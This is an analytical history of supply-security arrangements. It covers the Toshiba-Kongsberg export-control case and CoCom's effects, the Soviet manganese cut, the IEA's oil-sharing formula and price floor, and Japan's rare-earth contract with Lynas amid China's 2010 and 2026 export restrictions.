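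Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis machine, which CoCom's rules allowed, for an electricity company in Leningrad. No inspector questioned the application or noticed that a different machine left the country. Some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard near Leningrad. Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install it. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more propeller-making machines, each with five axes.

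Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager demanded money for his silence in December 1985 and wrote to CoCom when he was not paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

The sale clearly helped the Soviet navy, but estimates of how much are uncertain. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. A newspaper report said only that modifying American detection equipment could cost more than $10 billion. Japan disputed the American view of the damage, and the Soviet navy had also made its own advances in quieter submarines. When they made their estimates,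 American officials were still unsure which machines had made the submarine propellers. They first thought it was the nine-axis machines, then decided it was the five-axis ones.

Both governments reacted firmly after the sale became public. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade, charged its manager and reviewed every Kongsberg export licence since 1970. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five and planned to increase the number of its inspectors from 34 to 80. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although Wrubel found no evidence that the parent company had known of the sale.

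The US response was harsher still. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate rejected a permanent import ban by 78 votes to 19, then backed a ban of two to five years on Toshiba, Kongsberg and their affiliates. The Reagan administration opposed this because it feared that other countries would punish American companies in the same way and that allies would be less willing to take part in CoCom. American manufacturers also lobbied against it. Apple, for example, had no other supplier for the printer in its desktop publishing system.

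Congress put the sanctions into the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, with exemptions that included essential defence goods. A company convicted of selling CoCom-controlled goods to a forbidden country without a licence would lose access to the US market for two to five years. Washington threatened companies because its allies no longer needed the aid it had threatened to withhold from governments in 1951.

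### Controls or planning?

In 1987 the National Academies' panel judged that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technologies. A year later the National Research Council, the academies' working arm, gave the same estimate for many computer technologies (Reppert, *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports*, Associated Press, 1988). Only the part of this lag that the controls caused counts as delay.

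Much of the Soviet lag had domestic causes. Factory managers ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their short-term quotas. Secrecy isolated laboratories from each other and from the factories meant to use their work. Copying Western products did not solve the problem, because an engineer cannot work out from a finished dense chip the process needed to make it. Even with all the instructions, American companies needed great care and a long time to reproduce a product in their own foreign factories. The 1987 panel suspected that reliance on outdated Western equipment had widened the Soviet lag in some fields, particularly computing.

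The panel also thought that more Western technology would be unlikely to close much of the Soviet Union's gap with the West as long as the West kept innovating. If that is right, most of the gap would have existed without CoCom.

Production tools are the main exception. The panel thought that a few diverted computers would seldom matter, but that even a few production tools could, because each one makes many products. The 1988 report singled out advanced chip fabrication lines for control, and its committee expected Western technology used directly in production to help the Soviet Union "tremendously". The 1991 panel found that Soviet forces still depended on some Western technology that the country could not make or could make only at inordinate expense.

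American officials had argued since the 1950s about whether the controls worked. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that a country as strong as the Soviet Union, which gave priority to its armed forces, would lose virtually no military power because of trade controls. An official named Williams answered doubts about the controls by citing Soviet smuggling as a sign that they were working. Both records are in a document archive kept by the non-profit organisation ICAAD. The smuggling is evidence that Soviet buyers wanted the goods and could not easily get them legally, but it doesn't show how long they had to wait.

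Dulles's argument holds up better for weapons than for industry. The 1987 panel found that many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones, because the armed forces had priority for the best scientists, equipment and stolen designs. CoCom therefore probably had the least effect on the Soviet military, the sector it was created to weaken.

The lag did not shrink in CoCom's last years either. According to Pentagon figures in the National Academies' 1991 study, the United States led in 15 of 20 military technology areas in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. The increase is small, and one of the two gains was in power sources, a category the Pentagon had redefined in the meantime. The Soviet economy was also in growing disorder by 1990, so the figures cannot show that the tighter controls of the 1980s caused the gains. CoCom probably slowed Soviet production of chips, computers and precision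 parts, but central planning better explains most of the five-to-ten-year lag.

### The manganese cut

The Soviet Union appears to have retaliated by cutting manganese shipments to the United States before CoCom had met. The United States imported about 90% of the manganese it needed, and the Soviet Union was a major producer. The Soviet share of American needs had been large before the war and was growing again after it. In 1948 the Soviet Union shipped 387,000 tonnes, a quarter of the American import requirement, according to the CIA's *Manganese in the Soviet Bloc* (1955). It shipped 74,000 tonnes in 1949, 59,000 in 1950 and almost nothing after that.

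American controls on exports to the Soviet bloc were in place more than half a year before Moscow cut its own shipments late in 1948. From 1 March that year, every American shipment to the Soviet Union and its satellites needed an individual licence, and officials were using their discretion to refuse some, according to a Department of Commerce memorandum (1948). The official American account nevertheless blamed Moscow. The Foreign Operations Administration told Congress that the Kremlin had "suddenly reduced its shipments" and that Western controls took effect only in the 1950s.

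The CIA's analysts dated the stop to 1949, which is consistent with a cut in late 1948. They attributed it to a change in Soviet policy together with Western trade restrictions. Geopolitical Monitor, a present-day outlet, links the cut to the Soviet blockade of Berlin, which began in June 1948. The controls and the blockade were both part of worsening relations between the Soviet Union and the West, so their effects are hard to separate.

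The cut may also have had a commercial reason. The Soviet Union sold ore to pay for foreign machinery, and Time magazine noted in 1947 that the United States got manganese and chrome in return for its exports. Once Washington began refusing licences for machinery, Moscow had less use for dollars. American controls were therefore probably one cause of the cut, whether Soviet officials meant it as punishment or saw less point in selling. CoCom did not yet exist, so they would have been responding to American licensing.

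The loss of Soviet manganese ore hurt for a few years. American buyers turned to Ghana, India and South Africa. Western governments, especially the American one, had to pay for new mines, and steel-producing countries bid up the price of the ore. By the end of 1952 manganese was no longer particularly scarce. CIA analysts concluded that the cut had only a temporary effect and had worked against the Soviet economy, because customers who once relied on Soviet ore could now do without it.

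Soviet manganese ore reappeared through European dealers in late 1952, and in 1953 Soviet representatives offered it directly to American buyers. In January 1954 they offered the United States 600,000 tonnes in exchange for 20,000 tonnes of butter. No deal followed, but Western Europe was more receptive. Britain imported about 98,000 tonnes between December 1953 and May 1954, and Belgium and France signed three-year trade agreements that included manganese. India and the Philippines, which also sold manganese, soon reported competition from Soviet ore.

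In 1954 the Foreign Operations Administration warned Congress that if importers went back to Soviet ore whenever Moscow chose to sell it, the mines that had expanded to replace Soviet supplies would lose their customers, and Moscow could then withdraw the ore again. A NATO paper raised a similar concern that growing Soviet chrome sales threatened export earnings, particularly Turkey's. The Battle Act did not prevent this, because it restricted what allies sold to the Soviet bloc but left them free to buy its ore.

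## The International Energy Agency and its oil price floor

In 1954 American officials feared that cheap Soviet manganese would ruin the mines that had replaced Soviet supplies, and they had no tool to prevent this. In 1976 the oil-importing countries adopted one for oil, a minimum import price, through the International Energy Agency (IEA). They had founded the agency in November 1974 after an embargo by Arab exporters. Its founders wanted to secure their own supply without trying to deny goods to any country, and the countries they left out were the sellers.

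### Why the importers needed a new agency

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and four other countries. By 1 January 1974 exporters had raised the reference price of a barrel from $2.59 to $11.65.

The importers failed to respond together, according to the first volume of the IEA's official history. Western Europe already had a plan for sharing oil through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of industrial countries. The plan needed unanimous approval, and no government proposed using it. European stocks covered about 70 days of consumption, against a recommended 90. Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first executive director, later blamed mainly a lack of information, but also too much trust in the market and a fear of offending the exporters.

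US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for joint action in December 1973, and on 18 November 1974 sixteen governments signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the treaty that created the agency. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, did not join. Some industrial oil exporters, such as Norway, later belonged to the agency.

France also stayed out. At a conference in Washington in February 1974, its foreign minister, Michel Jobert, had opposed the plan as an American attempt to lead Europe into confrontation with the exporters. France preferred to negotiate its own supplies with Arab governments. It joined only in 1992.

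### How members would share oil

Each member must hold emergency oil reserves. The treaty first set the minimum at 60 days of net imports and provided for a rise to 90, which is still the rule. Members together held 109 days' worth in 1975 and 193 in 1986, according to the second volume of the IEA's history, although a few countries fell below the minimum at times.

The sharing system starts when the group loses, or can expect to lose, at least 7% of its oil consumption. Every member must then cut its own consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the loss reaches 12%. Members then transfer oil to one another according to a formula.

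The unanimity rule had paralysed the OECD plan, so the agency's founders reversed that rule. The secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, decides whether supply has fallen far enough to trigger sharing. Members must then act within 24 days unless about three quarters of them, with at least 60% of the votes, decide otherwise, so the United States cannot block sharing alone.

Suppose three members together use 2 million barrels of oil a day and import half of it. Exporters then cut their sales to country B, which has no oil of its own, by 200,000 barrels a day. The group has lost supply equal to 10% of its consumption, so each member must cut its use by 7%. The figures in the table are in thousands of barrels a day.

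| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Own production | 600 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Normal imports | 400 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Supply after the cut | 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 1,800 |
| Consumption allowed after saving 7% | 930 | 465 | 465 | 1,860 |
| Taken from own stocks | 24 | 30 | 6 | 60 |
| Supply right | 906 | 435 | 459 | 1,800 |
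| Oil received (+) or handed over (−) | −94 | +135 | −41 | 0 |

After the 7% saving, the group needs 1,860 but has only 1,800. Members cover the missing 60 from stocks, in proportion to the reserves they are required to hold. Required reserves depend on imports, so B, with half the group's imports, covers 30 of the 60. A country's supply right, the amount of current production and imports it may use, is its allowed consumption minus its stock draw. B's supply right is 435 but it has only 300, so A and C must let it have the other 135 at normal commercial prices.

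Without sharing, B would lose 40% of its oil and the others would lose none. A 90-day reserve would cover B's whole loss for 225 days. With sharing, all three would each consume 7% less. Exporters therefore gain little by singling out one member, as they had done with the Netherlands.

The treaty has no formal penalties, but a country gains little by cheating. The formula treats every country as if it had saved its 7% and held its full reserve, so a country that did neither would run short.

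A second trigger applies when only one member loses supply. That member must absorb a loss equal to 7% of its consumption, and the others supply the rest.

### A minimum price for imported oil

Sharing oil could help members through a shortage, but to depend less on OPEC they needed new energy sources, most of them far more expensive than oil from the Persian Gulf. A company that opened a North Sea field that needed $6 a barrel to break even had to worry that exporters might cut their price to $4 for long enough to bankrupt it.

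In February 1975, Kissinger proposed that the importers set a common floor below which imported oil could not sell, and invest $500 billion in alternatives over ten years, according to Time's *Kissinger Lays Out His Floor Plan*. OPEC was then charging $10.80 a barrel. Kissinger wanted OPEC to accept a large price cut in return for stability, and warned that prices might otherwise collapse once the new sources were producing.

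The agency's governing board accepted the idea in March 1975 and planned to set the price by July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Members took until 30 January 1976 to agree on $7, which they called the minimum safeguard price. If the world price fell to $5, each member would have to add about $2 at the border through a tariff or tax, or use another approved measure such as an import quota. The importing government would keep any tariff revenue, and the North Sea field would remain viable. The price floor that the United States proposed for critical minerals in 2026 also relies on border measures.

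Japan and Western Europe objected that the price floor would make them protect American investments. They depended on OPEC oil far more than the United States did, so they stood to gain more from a price collapse. Japan's foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, called the plan "beyond the bounds of reason" for his country. Critics in both places feared a long commitment to expensive energy with uncertain returns.

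A floor of $7 was about a third below the going price, so it would have cost nothing unless OPEC's price collapsed. But a floor that low also did little for the most expensive American projects. Time reported that Atlantic Richfield and three other companies had just suspended an oil-shale plant in Colorado after its estimated cost rose from $450 million to $800 million. Imported oil was selling for more than $10 at the time, so a $7 guarantee was very unlikely to bring them back.

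The US Federal Energy Administration concluded in 1974 that oil at $7 a barrel would revive wasteful consumption and stimulate little production, and so increase American dependence on imports. This showed that a $7 floor was too low to keep imports down, but without a floor the price could have fallen further and imports could have risen more.

Arthur Okun, a former chief economic adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, objected to the whole strategy. He thought importers should ask OPEC countries for sealed bids, because sooner or later some of them would undercut the others. He warned that if the importers negotiated as one, they might strengthen OPEC's role as its members' bargaining agent. OPEC's discipline at the time weakened his argument. Its members had cut output by 21% in a year to hold the price, and Libya had cut its own by 72%.

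The American promise was also conditional. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft told President Gerald Ford that the State Department believed the president could impose the floor under the national security provisions of the Trade Expansion Act. But to avoid a confrontation with Congress, American negotiators had said that the agreement committed the United States only to what the president already had the authority to do. If he lacked the authority to impose the floor, he would have to ask Congress for it once the price had fallen. The promise therefore gave little assurance to an investor planning a plant that would run for twenty years.

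Scowcroft added that no member expected the programme to substantially weaken OPEC soon. He thought cooperation might strengthen the importers' position after four or five years.

### Why no one used the floor

No member ever applied the floor or proposed applying it. The world price stayed above $7, rising to between $25 and $30 by late 1979 and to around $40 a year later on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery. The members also never made the further decisions needed to put the floor into operation. It remained on the books, and in 1994 the IEA's historian treated it as a curiosity.

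Inflation helped make the price floor irrelevant. Members could change the $7 level by a vote, but they did not index it to other prices. US consumer prices nearly doubled between 1976 and 1986, so an indexed floor would have risen to about $13.50. When oil fell to around $10 in mid-1986, that floor would have taken effect, and members would have had to decide whether to tax cheap oil while their voters were benefiting from it.

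No one used the floor, so it cost members nothing, and it is impossible to know whether they would have honoured it. It may have reassured a few investors in its first years, but after 1979 high oil prices gave them a much stronger reason to drill.

The agency's targets for reducing imports present a similar problem. In 1977 members set a limit of 26 million barrels a day for 1985, and by 1980 the secretariat was advising them to aim for 22 or 23 million. Imports were falling, but ministers had already worried in 1979 that members would meet the target mainly because their economies were growing more slowly than assumed.

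### The 1979 shock

Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978 as its revolution spread. In March 1979 the agency's board expected a shortfall of about 2 million barrels a day, or 5% of members' consumption, which was too small to trigger oil sharing across the whole group. Members agreed to cut their demand by the same amount, but the promise was not legally binding and did not specify how much each country would cut. Oil prices doubled that year.

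In May, Sweden became the first country to ask for help under the single-country trigger, which the founders had designed to keep politics out of the decision. Its shortfall was above 7%, but members set the trigger aside. The board found too little support for the request and sent it back to the secretariat, which attributed the shortfall to a severe winter, Sweden's price controls and reduced Soviet deliveries. Several oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased. In 1980 Lantzke wrote to members that the system was not meant for shortages caused by normal market forces or strikes.

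The harm in 1979 came mostly from higher prices, which the sharing formula did not control. Companies and governments hurried to buy more oil than they needed, which raised the price for all of them.

Members did better when Iraq and Iran went to war in September 1980 and the market lost about 4 million barrels of oil a day. They urged companies to avoid unusual purchases and to use their stocks, and the worst was over by January 1981. Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, in a 1982 study quoted in the IEA's history, thought the oil companies would probably have done much the same without being asked, because their tanks were full and interest rates were high. They still credited governments with helping to end the crisis by not bidding against each other and by letting companies run down compulsory stocks.

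### From sharing to releasing stocks

Members concluded that they should act earlier and through a simpler process. In 1984 they agreed on a procedure for releasing stocks together before a shortage reached 7%. The United States had pressed for this approach, according to the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal. Members have since used the procedure six times.

| Year | Cause | Amount |
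|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | Plan for 2.5 million barrels a day, partly through savings |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 (two releases) | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 183 million barrels |
| 2026 | War with Iran | 400 million barrels pledged |

A release adds supply and should lower the price, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences on the market. Oil fell by about a third in one day in January 1991, when the release began, but the bombing of Iraq had started hours earlier and traders could see that Saudi oilfields were safe. For 2022, the US Treasury estimated that American and allied releases had lowered petrol prices in the United States by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. That range is wide, and the estimate comes from the government that ordered the largest sales.

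The 2026 release was a much harder test. War with Iran began on 28 February, and by 11 March exports through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen below 10% of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the strait in 2025, so the 400 million barrels equalled 20 days of normal traffic. By mid-October members had released about 330 million barrels (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026), or 1.5 million a day, less than 8% of the strait's 2025 traffic.

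Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026) reports that oil had risen to almost $120 a barrel before the decision. Diesel prices reached records in many countries that autumn. Prices might have gone higher without the release, but emergency stocks could replace only a small part of the missing oil.

Stockpiles also have to hold the right products. The United States promised 172 million barrels, all of it crude, while much of Europe's contribution was refined fuel (IEA 2026). Wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries, so the worst shortage was of diesel, which extra crude could not quickly replace. Magnet buyers have the same problem when mines open faster than the refineries needed to process their ore.

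Members contributed unevenly. The United States and Japan promised almost 60% of the total, and Japan said before the vote that it would release oil whatever the group decided. Canada and Mexico offered extra production because they had no stocks to release under the plan.

In the autumn, President Donald Trump threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other countries put more of the fuel on the market. The Group of Seven, a forum of large industrial democracies, then agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). Analysts doubted that all of it was new. An export ban by the United States, the IEA's largest member, would have been the kind of behaviour the agency's founders wrote the sharing rules to prevent.

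IEA members still had about 1.1 billion barrels of public stocks in October, including more than 200 million of diesel. But a US federal watchdog warned that the American reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size, according to Occhino (2026) in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*.

When members release emergency stocks, the price also falls for everyone else, including countries that hold no stocks, because oil trades in one world market.

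### How the exporters responded

OPEC did not impose another embargo in response to the agency's founding. At a summit in Algiers in March 1975, its leaders offered to talk but insisted that a conference must also cover the raw materials of developing countries. They also declared that artificially low prices had led the world to use up its oil too fast.

The agency had tried from the start to avoid looking like an alliance against OPEC. The board told members to explain to OPEC governments that the agency was "not a counter-OPEC institution", and the treaty disclaimed any aim of winning a larger share of the world's oil in an emergency. Washington nevertheless wanted the importers to show solidarity before they negotiated. The board recommended accepting a French invitation to preparatory talks only after agreeing on the principle of a price floor, among other measures, so the floor was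 a bargaining position as well as a promise to investors.

The Conference on International Economic Co-operation, which met in Paris and ended in June 1977, had 27 participants, 19 of them developing countries. The agency and OPEC attended as observers, and France could host because it belonged to neither. The delegates agreed that the age of oil would end and that all countries should save energy. They could not agree on the price of oil, on whether to link it to the prices of the exporters' imports, or on how to continue the talks.

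Formal dialogue resumed only in 1991, when ministers from exporting and importing countries began a new series of conferences and the agency held meetings of experts from both sides. The ministers' conferences grew into the International Energy Forum, whose secretariat has been in Riyadh since 2003.

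## Japan, Australia and rare earths after 2010

Japan has used a narrower arrangement than the IEA's to secure its rare earths. After shipments from China stopped in 2010, a Japanese state agency and a trading company invested in the Australian miner Lynas, and in 2026 they guaranteed it a minimum price. The IEA's members also agreed on a minimum price, for oil, but never had to apply it. The partnership with Lynas aims only to secure supply, not to deny it to another country. China's restrictions on exports to Japan in 2026 have severely tested the partnership.

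### The 2010 interruption

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler rammed Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain, and on 19 September it extended the detention. Two days later Japanese companies began to report that rare earth shipments from China had stopped.

Japan released the captain on 25 September. Chinese customs offices cleared some shipments a few days later, but delays lasted into November. Alabaster (2010), in *China restarts rare earth shipments to Japan*, called the disruption a two-month de facto ban. At the time, China produced 97% of the world's rare earths.

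The Chinese government denied restricting anything. Its commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested that Chinese traders might have stopped selling because of their own feelings about Japan, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) surveyed 152 firms that October and received 66 replies. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported difficulties (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). Some said customs officers had refused their licences, and 45% said officers had held their goods in the customs area.

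Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, doubted that Beijing had ordered an embargo. He tracked 24 separate flows of rare earths into Japan, covering six customs categories at each of the four ports that handle most of these imports. An order from Beijing should have cut nearly all the flows, but 46% of them rose from August to September, 17% from September to October, and 41% in November. He concluded that any embargo was "a very ragged one".

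The September figures are weak evidence, as Johnston recognised, because the reported halt began on the 21st and ships take several days to reach Japan. October is a better test, and 83% of the flows did not rise that month. This is consistent with a serious but incomplete halt, but also with a policy that predated the dispute. In July China had cut its export quota for the second half of the year by about 72%, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

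Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, argue that the quota cannot explain the timing of the halt. Traders did not expect exporters to use up their quotas before late October, and exporters with plenty of quota left also stopped selling. Customs categories mixed expensive heavy rare earths with cheap ones, and Chinese material may have reached Japan through other countries. In 2012 the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, acknowledged that China had halted shipments. Wang, Cook and Teixeira nevertheless think officials seized an opportunity rather than carrying out a long-prepared plan.

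The evidence for a deliberate halt is strong, but it doesn't show that the halt was complete or who ordered it. Japan belonged to no rare earth grouping that China could have been retaliating against, so the halt was not retaliation in the sense used for the other cases. Japan released the captain, but China was also applying diplomatic pressure at the time. Seaman (2012) reports in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* that the halt also hurt Chinese factories that needed Japanese parts containing rare earths, and he thinks this was an important reason China ended it.

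### Using less and buying elsewhere

METI called for proposals on 1 October 2010, while shipments were still disrupted. It offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies and hoped to cut reliance on China by a third. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 aimed to use less rare earths or find substitutes, and 62 dealt with recycling. Only seven aimed to find new suppliers, and the other 26 were for experiments and assessments of facilities.

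Efforts to reduce demand brought quick results. Magnet makers learned to recover up to 30% of the raw materials they needed from their own production waste, and some glass makers polished with zirconium instead of cerium oxide. Japan imported 28,500 tonnes of rare earths in all of 2010 and 6,100 tonnes in the first half of 2012. Seaman attributes much of the fall to a weak economy and the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, so the subsidies explain only part of it.

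Finding new sources took longer. A venture between the trading company Sumitomo and Kazakhstan's state nuclear company opened a plant in 2012, and other Japanese companies invested in Vietnam and India. The state resources agency, JOGMEC, built stockpiles and helped companies invest in foreign mines and refineries, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026).

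JOGMEC's largest commitment was to Lynas. In April 2011, it and the trading house Sojitz provided the company with $250 million in loans and equity, according to METI. They invested through a jointly owned company, Japan Australia Rare Earths (JARE). Lynas would mine in Australia and separate the elements at a new plant in Malaysia. The news site Quartz contrasts JOGMEC, which can finance projects, with the US Geological Survey, which studies rare earths but cannot fund a mine.

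Vekasi tested whether the 2010 dispute led Japan to diversify its rare earth suppliers. She measured the variety of suppliers each month from 2005 to 2014 and compared Japan with the United States, which faced the same Chinese quotas and similar prices. Japan's purchases became significantly more diverse after September 2010, even after she accounted for quotas and prices. She found no such effect in the United States.

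The comparison supports her view that fear of political pressure drove the change. But her main variable only separates the months before the halt from those after it, so it also picks up other changes in Japan, such as the new subsidies and the earthquake. To address this, she used internet searches for rare earths instead and got a similar result.

Her measure also counts Vietnam as an independent supplier, although much of what Vietnam sold to Japan came from Chinese mines. The same problem affects the most impressive figure from the period, Seaman's finding that China's share of Japan's imports fell from 82% in 2010 to 49% in early 2012. Vietnam supplied nearly 13% in the first half of 2012, and Laos, which had no working rare earth mine, supplied almost 2%. If all of this came from China, China's real share was about 64%.

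### The trade case and the fall in prices

In March 2012 Japan, the United States and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about China's restrictions on rare earth exports. It was Japan's first WTO complaint against China. The case concerned quotas and duties that applied to all foreign buyers, not the 2010 halt. China argued that its limits protected the environment. The WTO rejected this argument in 2014, and China then abolished the quotas.

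By then the shortage was over. Prices had spiked in the summer of 2011, and buyers responded by using less and looking for other sources. Beattie (2015), in *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, credits the market as much as the trade ruling and notes that Chinese companies evaded their own government's quotas. Chinese authorities reported seizing 769 tonnes of smuggled rare earth products in 2011. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) also attributes the end of the shortage to supply and demand.

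Lower prices helped Japanese manufacturers but badly hurt Lynas. Its Malaysian plant started commercial production in February 2013, after prices had peaked, so it had to repay its construction loans from much smaller revenues than it had expected. Molycorp, which ran the main American mine and which Japan had also encouraged as an alternative to China, went bankrupt in 2015.

Lynas survived largely because its Japanese lender, JARE, wanted the rare earths more than prompt repayment. JARE postponed repayments and lowered the interest, and in April 2015 JOGMEC began helping Lynas improve its operations. A commercial lender would have had little reason to make these concessions. A price floor would have helped Lynas earlier, but the 2011 deal did not include one.

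### How dependent Japan remained

Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell sharply after 2010 and then rose again. No single source gives a consistent yearly series, and the available figures measure different things. Metalnomist's *Japan's Growing Reliance on China for Rare Earths* (2024) uses customs data and converts imports into their metal content. A table from Japan's Ministry of Finance (2025) appears to cover only metals, not compounds such as oxides. It shows that 5,246 of the 8,335 tonnes imported in 2024 came from China. The 2025 estimate is from the Institute of Energy Economics, a Japanese think tank, as reported in *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*.

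| Period | China's share of Japan's imports | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85% | All rare earths | METI |
| 2010 | 82% | Compounds and metals | Seaman |
| Early 2012 | 49% | Compounds and metals | Seaman |
| Early 2018 | About 60% | All rare earths, by weight | Vekasi |
| 2020 | 58% | All rare earths | METI |
| First half of 2023 | 73% | Metal content | Metalnomist |
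| First half of 2024 | 80% | Metal content | Metalnomist |
| 2024 | 63% | Metals only | Japan's Ministry of Finance |
| 2025 | About 70% | Not specified | *Lessons from Japan's efforts* |

Some of the apparent rise in China's share after 2020 may come from the change in method, but the share also rose when the method stayed the same. Measured by metal content, it rose by 6.5 percentage points in a year. For metals alone, it rose from about 50% in 2018 to 63% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Develops Tech to Cut Heavy Rare Earth Use*. *Japan to pour investment into non-China rare-earth projects* (Hanafusa, 2020) reported that Japan's government had been aiming for 50% or less.

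Cost and demand explain much of the reversal. Rare earths from outside China cost more. A missile maker may pay the premium to reduce its risk, but a company selling to consumers probably won't. Japan's demand also grew faster than its new supply.

The record for heavy rare earths is much worse. Japan's customs codes did not separate most of them in the years Vekasi studied, so there is no series to compare with the one for all rare earths. China supplied about 92% of Japan's yttrium oxide in the first half of 2023 and 98.7% a year later. In January 2025 METI put Japan's dependence on China for heavy rare earths as a whole at 100%.

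Lynas began separating heavy rare earths only in 2025. Under a 2023 agreement, it had promised Japan up to 65% of its dysprosium and terbium in return for new investment. The first shipment of Australian heavy rare earths reached Japan in October 2025, according to Resources for the Future, three months before China tightened its controls.

### The 2026 contract

In March 2026 JARE and Lynas revised their agreement, which now runs to 2038. JARE must buy 5,000 tonnes a year of the magnet material neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), according to Lynas Rare Earths' *Enhanced JARE Agreement for Japanese Industry* (2026) and Argus Media's *Jare, Australia's Lynas expand rare earth supply deal* (2026). That comes to about 60,000 tonnes over twelve years. The price is market-based but cannot fall below $110 a kilogram.

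If Lynas's selling price rises above $150, it pays JARE 30% of the gain, up to $10 million per calendar year. The table applies this rule to one year's 5,000 tonnes, or 5 million kilograms, assuming that it covers only that quantity.

| Market price per kg | Value at market price | Lynas keeps | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $400 million | $550 million | Japanese side pays Lynas $150 million above market value |
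| $130 | $650 million | $650 million | No extra payment |
| $170 | $850 million | $840 million | Lynas pays JARE $10 million |

At a market price of $80 per kilogram, the floor adds $30. Lynas, JARE and each customer agree on the price the customer pays, so the extra $150 million could fall on JARE, Japanese magnet makers or both. If the magnet makers paid only the market price, JARE would bear all of it.

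At $170, the gain above the threshold is $20 a kilogram, or $100 million in total. Thirty per cent of that would be $30 million, but the cap limits the payment to $10 million, so Lynas still earns $168 a kilogram. The payment reaches the cap at a price of about $156.67, and Lynas keeps any gain above that price.

Resources for the Future suggests that the sharing rule reduces buyers' exposure when prices rise sharply. The effect is small, since at $170 the rule returns only 1.2% of the purchase price. A single year at $80 would cost the Japanese side as much as Lynas could pay back in fifteen years at the maximum, and the contract lasts only twelve. If the price stayed at $80 throughout, the price floor would cost the Japanese side $1.8 billion.

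The contract makes more sense as a payment for having a supplier outside China. It removes the danger that nearly ended Lynas after 2011, and Lynas expects the steadier prices to support further investment. Japan's target for NdPr supply in 2030 is 13,000 tonnes a year, according to the Japanese research journal ARC Watching (2025). The firm purchases would cover 38% of that. Lynas has agreed to make as much as 7,200 tonnes a year available to Japan, which would cover 55%.

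The terms for heavy rare earths are looser. JARE has committed to buying 50% of the heavy oxides that Lynas produces, out of the 75% reserved for Japanese industry. But there is no minimum tonnage, and the announcement sets no price floor for heavy oxides.

### China's restrictions in 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan could respond militarily in support of the United States if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China tightened its controls on dual-use exports to Japan. It did not say which goods were covered (Chavez 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). China already required licences for at least 16 minerals. Japanese buyers now faced stricter reviews and more uncertainty than buyers elsewhere, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth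 export restrictions*.

According to Chinese trade data in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, by July China had exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan since January, and no yttrium or scandium in unmixed form. Shipments of molybdenum powder, which is used in missile components, also ended in January. China stopped exporting some tungsten products in February and some gallium products for four months, and it exported antimonial lead only in February. Germanium and graphite exports barely changed.

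China also barred individual Japanese organisations from receiving dual-use goods. It added 20 to the list in late June, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, bringing the total to 40. In May Chinese authorities detained two employees of the Fuji Electric group for allegedly trying to take rare earth products abroad. Japanese buyers had relied on third countries to get around the 2010 halt, and the detentions made such routes riskier.

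China's exports of finished magnets to Japan also fell, by 35% from April to May, although China was not short of magnets. Evenett (2026) found in *Divide and Rule?* that in the six months after China's trade truce with the United States in late 2025, it shipped more magnets worldwide than in any of the previous four years, but distributed them unevenly among its trading partners.

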